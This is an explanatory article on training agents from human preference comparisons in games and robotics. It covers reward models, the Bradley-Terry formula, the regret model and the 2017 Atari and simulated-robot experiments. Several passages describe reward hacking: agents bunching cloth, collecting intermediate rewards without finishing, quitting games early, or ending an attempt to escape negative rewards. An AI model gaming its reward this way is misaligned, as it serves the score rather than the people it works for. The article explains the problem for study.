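# Learning from human preferences in games and robotics: methods, benchmarks and how much feedback agents need

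## Training an agent from human judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Board games and video games have built-in scores, but most tasks people want a robot to do don't. An agent can instead learn such tasks from human preferences. People watch the agent's behaviour, usually as pairs of short recordings, and say which they prefer, and the agent learns from their answers.

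### The basic terms

A robot arm folding a cloth might receive an *observation* ten times a second, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. It responds to each one with an *action*, a small movement of the joints or the gripper. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an action. Most policies output probabilities, so the arm's actions vary between attempts and it can find a better one by chance. A *trajectory* is the record of one whole attempt, with its observations and actions in order. A *clip* (papers call it a trajectory segment) is a short stretch of a trajectory, often a second or two.

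The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, is defined using the *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. An observation can leave out part of the state. For example, a camera above the table does not show a crease on the underside of the cloth.

After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, usually with later ones counting for less:

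R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The best policy has the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions, chance events and the policy's own randomness. Because the agent maximises a sum of rewards, the reward for a neat fold at the end can reinforce a good grasp at the start. Learning is slow in large part because the agent must work out which of several hundred actions deserve credit for that reward.

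Many algorithms therefore also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return the policy will collect from a given state onwards. They use it to estimate the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in the same state.

An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from the newest attempts and discards older ones, because a different policy produced them. An *off-policy* algorithm stores older attempts in a replay buffer and learns from them again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each hour of practice. That efficiency matters a lot for a physical arm, which wears out and can't practise faster than real time.

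### Why writing the reward is hard

For the cloth, an engineer has to write a function that turns sensor readings into a numerical reward. If the function rewards the arm for bringing two opposite corners together, the arm can earn the reward by bunching the cloth into a ball. Adding a bonus for flatness might teach it to press the ball flat. Rewarding only a finished fold avoids these problems, but an untrained arm moving at random will almost never produce one, so it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds partial rewards for steps along the way, but the arm can collect each of these without ever finishing the fold.

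*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly but is not what people wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid negative points.

Even an honest attempt at a reward function involves numbers that nobody has good grounds for, such as how many seconds of extra time one crease is worth. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observed in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that in many real domains designers set such numbers arbitrarily, because the algorithm needs them. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the choice of reward affects both what the agent learns to do and how fast it learns, so a designer may have to distort the description of the goal to get any learning at all.

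Alternatively, a person could provide the reward by scoring every movement the arm makes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A thousand hours is 25 forty-hour weeks of uninterrupted watching for one training run of one task, and at ten decisions a second it contains 36 million actions to score. Simulators make the problem worse because they can run far faster than real time, so the agent would have to wait for the person. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people find it hard to score every step consistently.

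To get round this, people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns from their judgements to predict how good each step is. The policy then trains on the reward model's predictions, continuously if needed, while people answer questions at their own pace. The policy can therefore learn from behaviour that nobody has looked at.

### What a person can supply

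Demonstrations are the most familiar form of help. The person folds the cloth by steering the arm remotely or moving it by hand, and the agent either copies the actions (behavioural cloning) or infers a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). This works well when somebody can do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras mounted on a hiker. Copying is prone to drift, because a small error puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next error is likely to be larger. Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this because the agent practises for itself, but most versions have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the inferred reward.

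A more fundamental limit of imitation is that an agent struggles to become better than the person it imitates, and people do not always act the way they would want a machine to act. Some bodies are also very hard for a person to control, such as a robot with many joints that does not resemble a human.

*Numerical ratings* don't require the person to perform the task. She watches an attempt and gives it a number, or marks it good or bad. However, she needs a stable scale, and the task doesn't provide one. She may give a half-finished fold a seven on the first morning and the same fold a three once the arm has improved. Kaufmann and colleagues describe absolute feedback as generally dependent on the agent's current policy, which acts as an implicit baseline.

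In a *comparison*, a person watches two clips and says which is better, without using a scale. Each answer is a *label*. If the clips show a robot arm folding a cloth, she only has to recognise the better attempt, and doesn't need to be able to control the arm or score the fold. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, who can't match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback on it. Coaches know their sport, however, and an ordinary judge may lack that expertise. Nor can any viewer pick the neater fold if the camera hides the difference. Even so, comparing clips clearly demands less of a person than demonstrating the task.

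A comparison carries little information, at most one bit if the only answers are "left" and "right". If the gripper happens to be held high in most of the preferred clips, the reward model may learn to reward the gripper's height instead of the state of the cloth. The two clips also have to be roughly comparable. If one begins with the cloth nearly folded and the other with it in a heap, the person may judge the starting position.

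Longer clips give the judge more context but don't show which moment she liked. Judging single steps removes that ambiguity but is tedious.

In a *takeover* (papers call it an intervention), the arm works by itself until the supervisor sees it going wrong, takes the controls, puts the cloth right and hands back control. This hints to the agent that something just before the takeover was bad and that what the person did next was better. The corrections also cover situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss. But the person must be present while the robot runs, react in time, and be able to rescue the task from an awkward position. Kaufmann and colleagues rank this kind of shared control as less demanding than full demonstration but more taxing than passive watching.

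Researchers often combine demonstrations and comparisons. A few mediocre demonstrations can train a robot arm well enough that its attempts are worth comparing, and people's comparisons can then guide further training.

### Early work on small tasks

Two groups independently developed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small, cheap robots. An expert can judge a swarm's joint behaviour from outside, but can neither demonstrate what a single robot should do nor specify its reward. In each round of the method, the robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against the earlier ones, the program fitted a score to the rankings, and a search guided by that score produced the next policy.

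The score was a weighted sum, w·u, where the vector u recorded the fraction of time a run spent in each of a few hundred recurring situations. A clustering algorithm identified these situations from the robot's sensor and motor readings. The weights w were chosen so that a preferred run scored higher than a less preferred one by a fixed margin wherever possible. An attempt to learn the score from the policy's network weights largely failed, because a tiny change in one network weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and so change the rest of the run.

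Akrour and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze, using a robot whose infrared sensors reached six centimetres. The robot had to show the expert 39 runs on average to reach the goal, compared with 140 for a search that consulted the expert about every candidate and didn't learn a score. However, the expert had to rank each new run against all the earlier ones, which is more work than making one comparison.

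The other starting point was *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), which ranked actions instead of whole policies. From a given state, the program tried each action, followed the current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by outcome. In the experiments, it derived these preferences from a known reward, not from human judgements. Fürnkranz, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues developed the approach into a general framework the following year. Their motivating example was chess, where annotated games contain judgements of moves and positions.

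In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked the expert only whether each new run was better than the best so far. The program chose each run by the expected usefulness of the expert's answer. They tested the method on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a simulated cancer treatment where the policy sets the drug dose. In both, after about 15 answers, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration.

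Watching whole trajectories is demanding. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead used pairs of short clips that began in the same state, most of them 10 to 20 time steps long. They kept a probability distribution over the expert's possible ideal policies and updated it after every answer. On mountain car, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. On acrobot, a two-link robot that must swing itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough and choosing them carefully gained little. The method needed a simulator that could restart from any chosen state, which is not possible with a real cloth on a table.

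These label counts are strikingly low, and there are two reasons not to carry them over to harder tasks. In the maze, in *APRIL*, and in the clip experiments, a program played the expert. Wilson and colleagues let theirs err when two clips were hard to tell apart, but it never got bored or changed its mind. (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag did later try the approach on a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck, with a human expert, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.)

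The tasks were also small. Mountain car has two state variables, and Wilson and colleagues gave the policy eight hand-picked features based on them, such as position, speed and their products. Christiano and colleagues later described Akrour's features as hand-coded too, but in the 2011 and 2012 papers those features were derived from the robot's own data. Either way, the program had only a short list of numbers to weigh, and no such list is readily available for a camera image of a crumpled cloth.

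In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Researchers later applied the same method to language models, where people compare written answers instead of video clips. The method became widely known there as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

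## How comparisons become a reward function

A reward model assigns a number to every step of behaviour, but a person comparing two clips gives only one answer for the whole pair. The standard method assumes that this answer depends on the total reward in each clip, and adjusts the reward model until the totals fit the person's answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, and most later work on games and robots has kept it.

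### From two totals to a probability

Take two clips, A and B, of the arm folding a cloth. For each step, the reward model reads the observation and the action and predicts a reward, r̂ (the hat marks an estimate). The predictions for clip A add up to a total:

R(A) = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₖ

A two-second clip with ten decisions per second has k = 20 steps. The sum has no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

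The simplest assumption would be that she always picks the clip with the higher total, but then a single slip would contradict the model. People do slip, especially when two clips are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, allows for this. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Totals can be negative, so the method uses exp(R) as the strength:

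P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) shows that only the difference between the totals matters:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If clip A has a total reward of 1.0 and clip B has 0.5, the person should prefer A with probability 0.62. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 is equivalent to about 87 Elo points.

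### Fitting the reward model

The training program compares these probabilities with the person's answers using the *cross-entropy loss*. For one label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her answer. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48 if she prefers A and −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97 if she prefers B. The program adds up the losses for all the labels and changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the sum.

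Each label raises the total for the option she prefers relative to the other. The size of this change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer she didn't choose, so surprising answers change the network most. That probability is 0.38 if she prefers A and 0.62 if she prefers B.

Each comparison adjusts the predicted reward of all 20 steps in a clip equally, because every step counts equally in the clip's total. Many labels are therefore needed to work out which steps the labeler liked. If steps with a flat cloth appear mostly in preferred clips, while steps with a raised gripper appear equally often in preferred and rejected ones, only the flat-cloth steps gain predicted reward.

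In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the judge could also call two clips equally good. Each clip then received half a label, and the loss was lowest when the model predicted the same total reward for both. If the judge said she couldn't compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair. The reward model still has to predict rewards for similar behaviour by the agent, but without a label from the discarded pair to train on.

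Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes

0.9 × P + 0.05

which lowers 0.62 to 0.61 in the example. The allowance matters more when the totals are far apart. If A leads by 10, the plain formula gives B a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so one misclick costs a loss of 10, and the network may distort many good predictions to reduce it. With the allowance, no answer has a probability below 5% and no loss exceeds 3.0. Christiano and colleagues justified this by arguing that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. (A later section covers measured error rates.)

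A neural network can memorise a few hundred labels without learning anything general. To limit this, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" held back about 37% of the labels as a check and penalised large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels.

### What comparisons leave undecided

Adding the same constant, c, to the predicted reward for every step raises the total for a clip of k steps by k × c. If two clips are equally long, the difference between their totals doesn't change, so comparing such clips can't determine c, however many labels people provide.

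Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. If an attempt can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal. A ten-step route earns −10 and a fifty-step route earns −50, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every step changes these returns to +10 and +50, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever. Yet the reward model still predicts the same preferences between clips of equal length.

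Knox and colleagues saw the problem in small grid worlds where attempts could end early. The standard method performed catastrophically there unless they added a workaround. They suggest the problem may be part of why researchers so often make every attempt run for a fixed time. Comparing clips of different lengths would also reveal the constant, if people really did judge clips by their total reward.

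Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but in the Bradley-Terry formula it raises the lead in the example from 0.5 to 1 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.73. The scale of a fitted reward model therefore reflects how consistent the person's answers are. It can't show how much the person cares, because someone with strong preferences who clicks carelessly can produce the same data as someone with weak preferences who clicks carefully. If the person's answers never conflict, scaling up the rewards always improves the fit, and only safeguards such as the penalty on large weights stop the scale from growing without limit.

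Since the zero point and the unit are partly arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues *normalised* the predicted rewards, shifting their average to zero and rescaling them to a constant spread. The policy then trains on rewards of a steady size even though the reward model keeps changing. They also trained several reward models separately, normalised each one's predictions because each model had its own zero point and unit, and then averaged the results.

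Normalising makes the constant consistent but not necessarily correct. After the shift, every below-average step has a negative reward. If dropping the cloth off the table ended the attempt, an arm that was performing badly could avoid further negative rewards by doing so.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions comparisons can't tell apart even with unlimited data. They began with a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares whole attempts. Two kinds of ambiguity remain:

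- *Unreachable steps.* Nobody ever sees them, so their rewards could be anything. If a robot later moves to a setting where such steps do occur, its behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise.
- *Potential shaping.* This gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. For example, with no discounting, the arm might gain 5 points for gripping a corner of the cloth and lose 5 for letting go. If it has to let go before the attempt ends, the two cancel out. Neither the comparisons nor the best policy changes.

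Short clips reveal more about the reward because a clip that begins before the grip and ends after it contains the 5 points but not the later deduction. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible step. But their proof allows comparisons between clips of any length, including a single step against an empty clip, which fixes the zero point. In practice the clips are equally long, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the comparisons, and the constant stays unknown.

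They also show that a person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. An example from Knox and colleagues shows why. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. A perfectly consistent judge who goes by the totals will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Her rankings therefore don't reveal whether the risk pays off on average, which it does only if the win is worth more than 10. If a judge errs more often when the totals are close, how often she errs shows how far apart they are.

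Inferring the size of a reward from people's errors requires that the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that the same question be asked many times, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Errors caused by boredom, for example, give no information about the size of a reward.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

All of this assumes that people compare only the rewards collected within the clips. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the agent is when each clip ends.

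Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination and every move has a reward of −1. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Most people would pick the first clip, but both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the return that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

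regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

where R is the total reward in the clip. From five moves away, the best possible return is −5. The first clip ends three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the same logistic formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

Subtracting the value of the starting position also means that a clip gets no credit for beginning with the cloth nearly folded. When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues replace the actual outcome with what the chosen action would earn on average, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Regret is then the negative of the summed advantages, under the optimal policy, of the actions in the clip.

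To test the idea, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was −1 for each move on ordinary road, −2 for each move on brick road, +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and the instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

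Regret predicted these answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 0.57, against 0.54 for summed reward. The improvement is small, and neither model predicts individual answers with much confidence. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, which is more direct evidence for regret.

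With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always led to one. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch it produced policies worse than moving at random.

The summed-reward method is less wrong in practice than the van example suggests, because the reward model doesn't have to reproduce the −1 per move. It can fit people's answers by giving positive rewards for moves towards the destination. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up on this misreading, points out that many researchers collect real human answers and then fit them as if people had chosen by summed reward. If people actually answer by regret, the network learns the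 optimal advantage of each step instead of its reward.

In a deterministic task, the optimal advantage is r + V*(next state) − V*(current state), ignoring discounting. This is the true reward plus potential shaping, so it has the same best policies. The misreading is therefore harmless in principle if the fit is accurate, but the unknown constant remains, and if it is large enough, the van would still avoid its destination.

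Regret also has practical drawbacks. People have to recognise good behaviour, which is harder in a task they don't know well. And V* depends on the reward function, so an exact calculation means solving a new reinforcement learning problem every time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues approximated it using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. This works on a grid, but is much harder with camera images of a cloth. (Some later methods avoid the calculation by training the policy directly on the comparisons.)

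Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a person may not know what the best policy would do. They assume instead that the person judges a clip by adding the reward within it to the return they would expect afterwards if the agent kept behaving as it has been. This seems more realistic for somebody watching a two-second clip. However, their formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so it favours a clip that merely starts closer to the goal. Their main experiments compare training algorithms and don't test whether people judge clips this way.

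Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to make people's answers fit the formula, rather than changing the formula. Showing judges the summed reward or the regret of each clip brought their answers close to the chosen model, but this requires already knowing the true reward. Training people to apply a model also worked, although in a follow-up experiment people trained on one task failed to carry one of the models over to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question takes the least effort of the three, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. This mixed result suggests that the wording deserves more attention than it usually gets.

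The dispute also affects simulated experiments, in which a program often labels clips by their summed true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of short clips, on the grounds that labelling short clips this way doesn't match human judgements. Using whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

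### Letting the value of a step depend on what came before

Models of preference based on summed reward or regret assume that the state contains everything relevant, but a person watching a video also remembers what has just happened. Christiano and colleagues accounted for a little of this history in Atari games by giving their reward model the last four screens as input. They suggested that a network with memory could process the whole sequence.

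Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built such a model and dropped a second assumption as well, that every moment counts equally. They replaced the plain sum with

w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₖr̂ₖ

Here r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The probability and the cross-entropy loss are calculated as before.

The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. Its first part processes the states and actions in order and summarises, for each step, what has happened so far. Its second part turns each summary into a reward and compares every step with all the others, including later ones, to set how much each reward counts. These weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the rewards, and adding a constant to every reward still has no effect on the predicted preference.

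While the agent trains, the network takes the agent's most recent steps as input and supplies the latest r̂ as the reward. The weights are not used, so the agent maximises a plain sum of rewards that the network learned as parts of a weighted average. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights in policy training to future work.

The method was tested on stored datasets of simulated behaviour, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. The same labels were also used to train an ordinary network that judges each step separately and a network that has memory but weights all steps equally. Each score below is an average over four datasets. For the maze and walking tasks, a score of 100 means expert performance. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

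| Task | True reward | Preference Transformer | Memory, equal weights | Each step separately |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 74.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

The large gain is in the maze, where the robot's heading matters. For the arm, the gain over the ordinary network is under two points, and the ordinary network did better on one of the four datasets. Memory alone helped little in the maze, which suggests that the weights contribute something, although the two networks with memory also differ in other ways. In a pair of maze clips that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

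The clearest case for giving a reward model memory comes from Kim and colleagues, who used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated, which a single step doesn't show. An agent trained with the ordinary reward model, which has no memory, failed to learn the double backflip.

The authors, who know the tasks well, answered all the comparisons themselves. It is unclear whether the extra flexibility also helps with noisier answers from ordinary judges, since a more flexible model can also fit the noise. The authors found that people often disagreed with a program that picks the clip with the higher summed true reward, because the program missed things like the robot's direction.

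### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

Despite these criticisms, the 2017 formula is still widely used. *PrefMoE* (2026) replaces the single reward network with a mixture of several, but still sums their predicted rewards and fits them with Bradley-Terry and cross-entropy. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the formula's appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it.

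Some researchers instead change the question they ask people. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two-way choices as ambiguous and noisy in practice, and replaces them with preferences that people express more freely. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes another option, in which the person also says how strongly she prefers a clip. The program might then record "slightly better" as 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0.

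In the second option, she ranks several clips, and the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the clips, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three clips with totals of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the chance of that order is 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. Yu and colleagues note that a ranking carries more information than a single comparison but takes more effort. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) avoids the human effort by having a vision-language model rank clips of a simulated robot arm, and compares Bradley-Terry with Plackett-Luce on that task.

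*Robometer* (2026), a reward model intended for many robots and tasks, departs further from the standard method. Bradley-Terry scores each clip separately and combines the two scores only in the loss. During training, Robometer's network takes both videos as input and can compare them directly before predicting which better satisfies a written instruction. Other outputs of the network estimate progress and success for a single video, because an agent in training needs a reward for its own behaviour and has no second video to compare it with.

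On tasks unlike those in training, replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with this direct comparison raised the agreement between the predicted and correct rankings of attempts from 0.325 to 0.655, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain may depend on the method's use of a large pretrained video model. The main reason given for the design is that model's ability to relate one part of its input to another. A small reward network trained from scratch on a few hundred labels lacks this ability.

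## The first large experiments, in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested their method on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. A year later, a team with some of the same members added demonstrations to the method and tested it on harder games.

### The training loop

The method has two networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that keep them up to date:

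1. The agent acts in the game or simulator. The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs. She picks one, calls them a tie or says she can't tell. The program stores every answer except "can't tell".
3. Another program refits the reward model to the stored answers and passes the new version back to the agent.

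All three processes run at once. If the person takes a break, the agent keeps practising with the latest reward model, and the next clips show what it has learned in the meantime. For Atari, the third process used only the latest 3,000 labels. Without that limit, each new label would have had less influence as the total grew, even though the new labels covered behaviour that the old ones did not.

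An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips show little good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues still collected 500 labels on such clips for each Atari game, and a quarter of all the labels for each robot task. In Atari, they also trained the reward model on these labels before training the policy, because the policy might otherwise have settled irreversibly on bad behaviour that an untrained reward model happened to reward.

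After that, the program asked for labels at a falling rate. In Atari, the rate after T steps of practice was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

so it had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. This was a compromise. The agent needs a good reward model early, which argues for asking most of the questions at the start. But a better agent reaches situations that no early clip showed, so some questions have to wait. (When Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every label at the start, the agents did badly.) With real people the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

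### Why the agents learned on-policy

Every time the reward model changes, the same behaviour earns a different reward. This is a problem for off-policy algorithms, because their replay buffers hold rewards that older versions of the model predicted. On-policy algorithms avoid it because they learn only from rewards that a recent version predicted.

Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *policy-gradient* algorithms, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. They kept settings that already worked with ordinary rewards, except for TRPO's bonus for keeping actions varied. They changed that bonus because an agent that has stopped trying new actions can't discover that the reward model now gives them higher rewards.

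Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at the game's normal speed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that such inefficient learning also burdens the person supervising the agent. They went back to off-policy learning and recalculated all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changed.

### Eight robot tasks and seven games

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them the agent had to make a robot move (one-legged, two-legged and four-legged robots, a swimmer and a two-legged "cheetah"), in one it had to reach a target with an arm, and in two it had to balance pendulums. The Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Every task and game has a true reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure how well it did.

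They also removed less obvious hints. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty in the true reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a reward model could have learned to read it. They also dropped the robots' penalty for using large forces, which a person watching a video can't see.

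Contractors with no knowledge of the method compared 700 pairs of clips for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. For comparison, some agents learned instead from a scripted teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and others received the true reward directly.

The contractors' instructions left little room for personal taste. For the one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and consider its height only when the clips were nearly tied. For BeamRider, a space shooter, they were told that hitting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". They also had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. These experiments therefore test whether an agent can recover a known goal from comparisons, more than whether it can learn a goal that people find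 hard to put into words.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward and so gave the agent useful feedback sooner.

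The Atari results were more mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels came close to the true reward or matched it.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, scripted labels eventually came close, but the agents learned more slowly. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, scripted labels never matched the true reward. The agents still improved a lot. They often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.
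- In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random almost never overtakes a car, so it rarely sees a reward. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the same algorithm learning from the true reward.

In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

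The human results are also less certain than the others. Each comes from a single run, while each scripted or true-reward result is an average of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. An author labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short.

A single run can be very misleading in this field. Matthew Rahtz spent eight months reproducing the method as a side project, which he described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). His simplest test was to train a dot to move to the centre of a square. When he repeated a successful run three times with the same settings, only one succeeded. He had earlier lost a couple of months to an error in how he normalised the rewards and the images, because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout.

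### Behaviours without a programmed score

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviors for which the benchmarks have no reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep its car level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

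Nobody has a true reward function for a good backflip, so the evidence is video. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and knew what the method needed, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether ordinary users could do the same.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip with one learned from a hand-written reward. That reward took two hours to write. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a sum of terms for height, joint movement and backward sliding, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The robot trained on it flipped, but much less elegantly. The agent with human feedback needed about 70 hours of simulated practice, which is practical in a simulator but would take a physical robot about three days of continuous hopping.

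### How much feedback, and at what cost

In Atari, 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the agent's 50 million. Christiano and colleagues put the share at "less than 1%" in the full paper, which fits this figure, and at about 0.1% in the conference abstract, which is too low for the Atari runs with 5,500 labels.

They estimated that a game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. They argued that because these costs were already similar, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That argument holds for a cheap simulator and a task that anyone can judge in a few seconds, but it is less convincing when the judge is an expert or when a real robot has to wait for the answers.

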